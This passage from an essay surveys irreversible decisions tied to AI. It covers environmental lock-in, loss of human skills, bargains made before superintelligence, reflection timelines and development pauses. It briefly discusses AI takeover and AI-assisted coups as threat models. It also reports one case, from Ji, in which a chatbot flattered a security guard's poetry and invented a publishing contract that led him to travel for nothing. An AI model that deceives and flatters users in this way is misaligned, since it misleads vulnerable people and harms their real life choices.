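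It is also unclear why anyone would have to decide soon about agents they will never meet. No rival is about to claim the benefits of cooperating with agents in another galaxy, and a civilisation could probably spend centuries on the question without losing much if it avoided harmful information. DiGiovanni accepts that some of these decisions aren't urgent in themselves, but he worries that their philosophical starting points may be set much earlier.

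These doubts probably explain most of the omission, given the main lists' selection criteria. Finnveden looks for issues likely to arise within about ten years, and MacAskill requires a predictable effect on the value of the future. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of evidential cooperation, which collects years of work on the subject, describes it as "not currently one of our research priorities". The lists do cover binding commitments, but mainly those that fix an AI system's own values or hold countries to a treaty.

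It is also not obvious what advice should accompany this entry. Advice to make no commitments yet could backfire, because surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that efforts to keep options open could delay the commitments that would make conflict less destructive.

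## What do people outside longtermism count as irreversible?

Most people outside longtermism aren't thinking of commitments towards distant civilisations when they call the effects of AI irreversible. They worry more about the power stations that data centres need, or the skills people may stop learning once machines can do the same work.

### Infrastructure and the environment

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment for Germany's computer science society, looks beyond the electricity and water that AI consumes to the harms that arise as AI spreads through farming, industry and energy. It calls these harms "potentially irreversible". For example, AI can help oil companies find new reserves and extract oil from fields that would otherwise lose money. One expert interviewed for the assessment compared this to fracking,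 which opened up reserves that companies couldn't reach before, and feared that AI would keep oil companies competitive for longer.

Schön and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that a past choice effectively rules out the alternatives. They distinguish it from path dependency, in which a past choice may only make the alternatives more expensive. Some lock-in is physical, because data centres and supply chains are expensive to replace. Some lies in how people and institutions think, as universities and standards bodies come to treat very large models as the normal way to build AI. They also describe a "governance lock-in", in which rules cover only AI's direct environmental impact and so give nobody a reason to develop a different kind of system.

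The evidence for these claims is thin, as Schön and colleagues acknowledge. They reviewed English-language literature without a fixed protocol, and one of them chose which works to include. They also interviewed six experts, two each on farming, oil and gas, and waste management, to illustrate the argument rather than measure how common the problems are. Their work is therefore better at identifying ways AI could cause lasting damage than at showing how much damage it will cause.

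Some of the damage would outlast the equipment. Suppose a data centre needs a one-gigawatt gas power station that runs 80% of the time for 30 years. It would emit about 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 84 million tonnes in all. A government could close the station early, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that 15% to 40% of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. After the full 30 years, that would be 13 to 34 million tonnes. Future technology might remove it, at a cost, but nothing could restore a species that died out when a mine destroyed its only habitat.

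Knowledge can also disappear. An interviewee who works on farming feared that farmers would come to rely on AI tools that ignore local crops, and that communities would gradually forget what they know about wild plants. Much of it has never been written down, so later generations might have no way to recover it.

### How technologies become hard to change

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles at some value, and before the first draw every value between 0% and 100% is equally likely. On average, the first two draws remove half of the variance in the final share, and the first 18 remove nine-tenths. If each added ball represents a customer choosing between two technologies, the first few customers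 largely determine the final market shares without meaning to.

A technology that wins by coming early isn't necessarily worse than its rivals. Economists often cite the QWERTY keyboard as a poor design that won this way, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was weak. In AI, Schön and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which matched comparable models with a fraction of the computing power, as evidence that the industry didn't have to favor size. But DeepSeek's success also suggests that developers weren't locked into that preference.

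In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that regulators can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change has become slow and expensive. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Governments did reverse the decision, but they couldn't repair the damage that lead had done to children's brains.

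Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that would be easy to correct if the choice turned out to be wrong. He didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Quasi-option value gives people a reason to wait for information, but his advice also helps those who have to act now. A hospital that adopts an AI system could follow his advice by keeping enough trained staff to work without the system.

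### Skills and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration warning of a loss of this kind in their own profession. One of them published it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems a week earlier.

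The medallists object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In the past, they write, a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. Some eventually became tools that everyone used. If AI produces answers faster than people can absorb them, this work may not happen. The medallists fear that mass-producing results "could destroy fertile ground" and that the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians would be lost. They don't call the loss irreversible, and they think AI could also deepen understanding if the people who control it make good decisions.

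William Thurston, an earlier Fields medallist, described a similar episode in a 1994 essay. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject because they expected him to finish it. He thought plenty of interesting work remained. David Gabai and others soon did important work on foliations, so the exodus was not permanent. But AI could drive people out of many subjects at once, leaving fewer people able to revive any of them.

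Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, doubts that anything essential would disappear. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Finding a ship's longitude once took great skill, he says, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. He also says mathematicians already rely on results too large for one person to grasp, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over thousands of pages. But that example also supports the medallists, because a small group of specialists has spent decades writing a simpler version of the proof, partly out of fear that nobody would understand the original after they died.

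In the same publication, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan puts much of the blame on universities, which rewarded people for producing papers long before machines could do it. If he is right, mathematicians could repair some of the damage themselves. For example, *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) suggests giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned.

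In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but not that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. Some, including him, care at least as much about solving problems. He recalls trying and failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11, but discovering a pattern in sequences of differences that helped him when he met the topic in class years later. Libraries can preserve proofs for centuries, but there may be nobody left who wants to read them if children stop making such attempts.

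In medicine, researchers have begun to measure the loss of skill. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics whose doctors had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. It also didn't test whether the doctors could regain their skill with practice, so it doesn't show whether any loss of skill is irreversible.

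### Individual lives

A decision can be irreversible for one person even if it affects no one else. Li's examples are a judge who publishes a sentence and an oncologist who commits a patient to chemotherapy. Each may act with only a few keystrokes but can't fully undo the effects.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) is about choices people make about their own lives. Ji builds on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of "big decisions", which change the people who make them, can't be revoked, and leave them aware of the life not taken. In her terms, someone who makes such a choice knowingly is "opting", while someone who slides into a new life through habit or circumstance is "drifting". Ji argues that AI can make drifting feel like opting. A system that ranks careers or predicts someone's chances can make one future look safe and obvious,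 although nobody can know in advance what living it would be like.

Ji's most striking case is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It named a place where he could meet an agent and sign, but nobody came, because the chatbot had invented everything. The guard printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's offices to ask for an explanation. Ji also describes a more ordinary case, in which a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, while AI is automating the junior jobs the degree was meant to lead to.

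Ji says disadvantaged people are most at risk because they have fewer trusted advisers and less ability to recover from a mistake. He wants AI systems to be honest about what they can't predict, to take account of people's circumstances, and to help repair the damage when their guidance leads someone to lose a better option.

His argument is philosophical, so the cases show what can happen but not how often it does. People have also always received bad career advice, though he doesn't stress that human advisers make different mistakes from one another. With 10,000 school counsellors, each with their own prejudices, many of the errors cancel out across a country. But if a million school-leavers consult the same model and it steers 2% of them wrongly in the same direction, 20,000 people end up competing for the same disappearing jobs.

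### Official and public warnings

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of Collingridge's dilemma that it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI improves faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Policymakers who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm, but those who act early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", so bad safety rules could also become hard to remove.

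The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations released in July 2026, warns that once policymakers have clear evidence, "it may be too late" for them to use it. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. One of the organisers, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, said the aim was to prevent "large-scale, potentially irreversible risks before they happen".

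Religious leaders have emphasized human dignity more. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that people would "condemn humanity to a future without hope" if they let machines take away their ability to decide about their own lives. In January 2025 the Vatican published a note on AI and human intelligence, *Antiqua et Nova*. *Antiqua et Nova* discusses the environmental harm from AI and its effects on workers' skills, and mentions researchers' concern that autonomous weapons pose an "existential risk".

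Scientists with no stated attachment to longtermism have used similar language. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expresses "extreme concern" about what the pace of AI means for humanity and civilisation, and adds that none of the signatories has significant involvement with AI companies. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is progressing, so people shouldn't dismiss the warning as company hype.

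### Giving weight to the worst outcome

The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear" in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), under which people deciding about powerful technologies give a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of great benefits. He argued that evolution proceeds in small steps and can survive its mistakes, but modern technology takes large steps and may leave no time to correct them. He also thought that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, however large the possible gain.

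Suppose a technology has a 99% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 1% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 1,000. Its expected value is

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89,

so someone who maximises expected value goes ahead. If irreversible losses count ten times as much as other losses, the result becomes 99 − 100 = −1, and the answer is no. Jonas would have refused any such calculation if the loss were the end of humanity. His rule also applies when waiting would teach people nothing, whereas quasi-option value is then zero.

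The usual objection to rules like Jonas's is that inaction can also lead to disaster. If AI could prevent a deadly pandemic, fear would be a reason both to build it and to ban it. Jonas's rule is easier to apply when only one of the options threatens humanity's existence, but people who disagree about AI often disagree about which options do.

Jonas is hard to classify as inside or outside longtermism. Like longtermists, he thought that people now alive have duties to distant generations. But he derived those duties from an obligation to let humanity continue, and didn't add up the wellbeing of everyone who might ever live.

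### Time spans, victims and evidence

Most of the harms that people outside longtermism describe would last for decades or a few generations, and many have already begun.

| Concern | How long the harm lasts | Who suffers most | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | Decades for buildings, over 1,000 years for some emissions, forever for lost species | Communities near mines and data centres, poorer countries, wildlife | Literature reviews, case studies, emissions data |
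| Loss of skills and understanding | A generation or more | Students, professions and those who rely on them | Practitioners' testimony, a few measurements |
| Misguided life choices | One lifetime | People with few advisers and little money | Individual cases, philosophical argument |
| Entries on longtermist lists | Up to millions or billions of years | Mostly beings who don't exist yet | Models, forecasts, expected value |

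The difference in time span largely explains why longtermist lists leave these harms out. Suppose civilisation could last a million years, each equally valuable, and a disaster halves the value of the next hundred. The loss is

0.5 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.005%

of the total, or a twentieth of what MacAskill and Moorhouse require of a grand challenge. A century of misery for billions of people would fail their test unless it also changed what came afterwards. Many critics regard this as a reason to reject the test. Someone who thinks a company owes compensation to the village whose water it polluted won't withdraw the claim because the universe is large.

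The two sides also disagree about what counts as proof. People can test a river for pollution today, but nobody can observe whether star systems are easy to defend. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini argue that predictions about transformative AI depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history, such as whether technological progress keeps accelerating. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini want historians and other outsiders to count as experts too, and warn that believing in transformative AI encourages companies and countries to race for it.

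AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote in January 2025, and its mathematical results have made it harder to doubt what machines can do. But those results don't show how societies will respond, or whether any response will last a million years.

### Do longtermist lists divert attention?

The best-known attack on longtermist priorities is *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. The acronym covers transhumanism, longtermism and five related movements. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to early twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they inspired the race to build AGI. In their view, a small and wealthy group has presented its own idea of utopia as the interest of all humanity, so attention and money go to imagined catastrophes while companies exploit workers, take people's data and gain power. They recommend building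 systems for specific purposes, which engineers can test properly, instead of a general system whose uses nobody can list in advance.

The history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Engineered pathogens would be just as dangerous if a racist had been the first to warn about them. But the origins of a list do matter when its entries depend on values more than facts. A claim that most future beings will be digital, and that their interests should shape policy now, needs more support than agreement among people who already share a philosophy.

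Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the charge of distraction directly in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People were generally more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how ministers divide their time or how foundations divide their money.

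The International AI Safety Report gives the critics some support. Its 2026 edition covers only risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition included. Two of its writers, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, work at Forethought, which published most of the longtermist lists. But its writers and advisers also include prominent sceptics of claims about AI catastrophe, such as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Bengio and colleagues also say they narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN panel, which covers the environment and human rights. Whether this division of labour diverts attention from the omitted topics depends on whether governments listen to the report or the panel.

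### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, of scenarios in which humanity loses control little by little. His two main targets are the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, build up until society collapses. Jedlička says both show society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". They include feedback that makes matters worse, but none that would slow the process, such as protest or new laws.

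He adds that people react to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. People who expect superintelligence might likewise strike, riot or start a war before it exists. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

A simple model shows what resistance could change. Suppose AI takes over 10% of the decisions that people still make each year. Without resistance, people make fewer than 1% of all decisions after 44 years. If they also win back 5% of AI's decisions each year, their share *h* settles where

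0.10 × *h* = 0.05 × (1 − *h*), so *h* = ⅓.

But people's power to win decisions back may depend on how much influence they still have. If the 5% shrinks in proportion to *h*, their share still falls towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their bargaining power in much this way. Jedlička is right that the scenarios should include resistance, but they could still happen if people resist too late.

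Conflict might also make outcomes harder to reverse. For example, a government facing riots over AI may install automated police. Jedlička himself lists path dependence and lock-in among the social processes that could redirect the future.

### Where the lists agree

Concentrated power is central to all six longtermist lists in the earlier table, and it is also the first condition that Schön and colleagues blame for environmental harm. They argue that a few rich companies can lobby against rules and are far removed from the people harmed. For instance, the environmental requirements that the European Parliament wanted in the European Union's AI Act became weaker during the final negotiations. Longtermists who fear an AI-enabled coup worry about a more extreme case, in which a group is so powerful that nobody can make it change course.

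Both sides also worry about competition that pushes companies to release systems before anyone understands the risks, and about people losing the ability to judge what AI tells them. Gebru and Torres's complaint that companies are gathering power could appear on Forethought's lists with little change.

People who agree about the danger still disagree about some of the remedies. Schön and colleagues want to "democratize data, models, and infrastructure", so that communities don't depend on a few suppliers. Longtermists who fear engineered pathogens often want to restrict access to the most capable models. Giving everyone access would weaken the companies that now control them, but it could also help a small terrorist group design a weapon.

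## Which decisions must be made before superintelligence, and which can wait for it?

An irreversible decision may not need work today, because superintelligence might later help people decide better. Some authors leave such decisions off their lists. Forethought's 2026 list, for example, covers only projects that people could start now, and omits immortality.

### What aligned superintelligence could take over

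On the all-or-nothing view of AI, every problem except alignment can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, but they agree that waiting makes sense for some problems. Chemists who search by hand for new drugs, for instance, add little if AI will soon search much faster. But waiting is a mistake under any of these conditions:

- The danger comes first. People could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize control of a country or an AI company. The more capable systems that followed would then obey them, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance of power.
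- The chance to act ends first. Treaties take years to negotiate, and leaders who take office before superintelligence arrives may still be there when it does. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many armed drones they build later. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win.
- Early work improves the help that AI gives. Researchers can collect data that makes AI useful on a problem months sooner, and officials can remove procurement rules that would keep it out of government. Developers can decide whether an AI adviser flatters politicians or questions their plans, and who else may use it.

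MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI-assisted coups to become possible before AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

The middle column of this table follows their sorting, except in the last row. The right-hand column applies the same reasoning to the parts of each decision.

| Entry | Reason to act before superintelligence | What might wait |
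|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Danger comes first | Almost nothing |
| Highly destructive weapons | Danger comes first | Defences that only better AI could design |
| Persuasion and collective reasoning | Danger comes first | Answers to the hardest disputed questions |
| Concentrated human power | Danger comes first, and the chance to act ends first | The design of a lasting world order |
| Competitive pressure | Chance to act ends first | Detailed rules for later industries |
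| Value lock-in mechanisms | Chance to act ends first | Any permanent choice of values |
| Rights of digital minds | Chance to act ends first | Votes for minds that can copy themselves |
| Space resources | Chance to act ends first | How to divide the stars |
| Nanotechnology and reshaping human preferences | None, since both will probably arrive late | Most preparation |
| Cooperation with distant agents | None, apart from the philosophical views that AI inherits | The commitments themselves |

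Most entries on the lists combine an urgent decision with one that can wait. Governments may have to decide early whether anyone can send probes to other stars, but could wait for superintelligent advice before deciding who gets which stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary ban on such probes for this reason.

However, the conditions are easy to meet. MacAskill and Moorhouse name just two challenges to leave for later, nanotechnology and preference-shaping, and they want a few people to develop expertise even in those. They say only that the others "could" qualify. A closing opportunity is also a poor reason to hurry if later governments will ignore what people agree now, as they might with a space treaty.

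### From 10,000 years to a few months

How much can wait also depends on how long people need to work out what they value. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), MacAskill imagined a long reflection in which perhaps 10 billion people would debate for 10,000 years.

By January 2026 he thought reflection might take little calendar time, because superintelligence could do so much of the thinking. He said so in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), which proposes a broader aim he calls "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Stefan Torges of Forethought has the impression that people in the field now take seriously the idea that reflection might last only weeks or months.

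The 2018 version comes to 100 trillion person-years of thought. Suppose AI systems think as much as 10 billion people do, and the total then grows 25-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated for AI researchers. In less than four years, AI would do 100 trillion person-years of thinking every month. If the total grew only fivefold a year, reaching that pace would take a little over seven years.

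In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) objects that reflection includes two activities. One is "learning", or forming more accurate beliefs, which AI can speed up enormously. People needn't follow all the reasoning, just as most patients trust a doctor without studying medicine. The other is "becoming", or changing what one values and how one decides. Torges thinks people have to go through this themselves.

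Suppose a man wants revenge. An AI simulates his future many times and reports that after years of reflection he would see that revenge does him no good. He may believe the report and still want revenge. Other simulations, in which he meditates or studies philosophy, might end with different values, and he has no neutral way to choose which future self to follow. If he wants an AI to decide for him, he must first choose whether it should serve his present values or the values he would come to hold.

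Predicting his choice wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose he would become generous or cynical depending on which the AI predicted. Either prediction would come true, so by picking one the AI would be choosing for him.

Torges concludes that reflection could finish within months only if people handed nearly all of it to AI. They would then be giving control of the future to versions of themselves whose aims they might find alien. He grants one exception in a footnote to his essay in Forethought's newsletter. Learning the moral facts would be enough if such facts exist and grasping them gives anyone an overwhelming motive to act on them.

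A defender of quick reflection could answer that people needn't gain experience at human speed. If people could live as software, someone running 1,000 times as fast as a brain would live through 50 years in 18 days. Torges doubts that the person who comes out of a simulation is the same one who asked for it, but this doubt matters less for someone who is already digital. People with biological brains would still not have changed, and would have to trust those who had.

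A better answer is that many decisions don't require people to know their final values. Two groups that disagree about what to do with the stars can still agree to divide them fairly, and change their minds later. MacAskill made a similar point to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in February 2026, using the US Constitutional Convention as his model. He said it fixed a way of deliberating that left room for experiment, rather than an outcome. This answer is compatible with what Torges says about values, but it doesn't cover decisions that depend on people's final values, such as which kinds of minds to create.

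Torges's argument doesn't support 10,000 years either. He says values take about a human lifetime to change, or arguably several generations, which suggests decades or centuries.

More time may not help if people reflect badly. In a comment on MacAskill's viatopia essay, Wei Dai argued that people disagree strongly about which arguments are good, and that most lack the ability or philosophical training to reflect on their values well. He added that moral debate is largely a competition for status, which participants have reason not to admit. He expects AI to worsen these problems, or at least not to help enough.

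### Bargains that depend on uncertainty

Waiting can also destroy the chance of a good agreement. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse argues that some bargains about the world after AGI, like fire insurance, can be made only before the outcome is known. His main example is an agreement between the United States and China to share future resources, made while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate.

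Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of gaining everything, and each values an outcome at the square root of its share. The gamble is worth

0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5,

and an agreed half is worth

√0.5 ≈ 0.71.

Both prefer the agreement before they know who will win. Once they know, sharing would reduce the winner's value from 1 to 0.71, so the winner has no reason to agree.

The square root means that each extra bit of resources is worth less than the one before. If value rose in proportion to the share, a guaranteed half would be worth 0.5, the same as the gamble, and neither side would gain from a deal. A government that mainly wants its own people to be safe and rich should prefer the guaranteed half, but one that wants to spread its ideology to as many stars as possible might not.

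The two sides also gain less from an agreement if one of them is already likely to win. In the square-root example, a leader with probability *p* of winning needs a share of at least *p*², and its rival needs at least (1 − *p*)². Moorhouse's own example gives 10,000 units to the winner and 1 to the loser, and assumes that each side values every tenfold increase equally. The table shows how much of the total is left to divide after each side gets the minimum it would accept.

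| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Rival's minimum | Left to divide | Left to divide in Moorhouse's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 98% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% | 94% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% | 9% |

Suppose the odds are even today, but news next year will give one side a 90% chance. The amount left to divide in the square-root example will then fall from 50% to 18%, whichever side the news favours. Moorhouse shows for his own example that two sides that learn the same things and update rationally should never expect this amount to grow. By contrast, the legislature considering an unrepealable rule could gain by waiting because it needed nobody else's consent.

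Moorhouse assumes the rivals agree on the odds. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each demands a share of at least 64% in the square-root example, so no division satisfies both. Governments racing to build AI might well be that confident.

Even if the rivals signed a deal, whichever side later pulled ahead would be tempted to break it. Moorhouse suggests that they could grow at the same pace and inspect each other, or have AI systems enforce the terms. He is unsure whether such a deal could hold, but is more hopeful than not. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad deal, but would also remove much of the benefit, because the stronger side could demand better terms at renewal.

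Individuals could bargain over unresolved moral questions. Suppose Ava and Ben each expect to have 50 units of resources. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that reflection will vindicate a moral theory on which each unit does 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care whether the theory is right. He promises Ava all his units if it is vindicated, in return for six of hers if it isn't. His expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, while the good she expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. They might agree on an AI system to judge the result, though courts may not enforce promises about income they don't have yet.

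People might also sign such deals before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. Moorhouse suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their future claims. He would also let a later AI system cancel deals that people should have recognised as unwise when they made them.

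Readers of finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Moorhouse's summary of his essay, proposed other agreements. Michael Dickens argued that if the United States and China can cooperate this closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to build it safely. Another reader preferred a single jointly built superintelligence, because two camps spreading through space might go to war.

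Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties agree only on general principles and trust wiser successors to interpret them fairly. That would let them commit early and still use later knowledge. But the eventual winner could more easily claim that it owes nothing under a vague principle than under an agreed percentage.

### How much time a pause buys

A pause in AI development would give people longer to reflect and bargain. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that the leading country might stop frontier development for one month as the intelligence explosion begins. Its leaders could use that month to decide whether to pause for another, and then perhaps several more. He also imagines a global convention with one month to write a constitution. The convention might adopt a temporary constitution and renegotiate it after a year. A one-month pause is easier to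 accept than a ten-year one, and leaders would decide on each extension with better AI advice than anyone has today.

Leaders could alternate short periods of reflection with making the decisions that can't wait. This partly answers the critics described in the EA Forum's entry on the long reflection, who doubt that humanity can make itself safe before it reflects. But the plan works only if leaders who have paused once want to pause again, and they might not after watching rivals catch up for a month.

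Current pauses delay dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was a 2 to 3 day delay in dangerous capabilities.

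Each day of Anthropic's delay therefore postpones dangerous capabilities by roughly 70 to 100 minutes. The company is continuing smaller-scale research, and its rivals can still train their own models. A complete worldwide halt lasting one month would postpone those capabilities by about a month, ten to fifteen times as long as Anthropic's delay does. MacAskill's pause would probably fall in between, because the leading country could stop its own laboratories but not those abroad.
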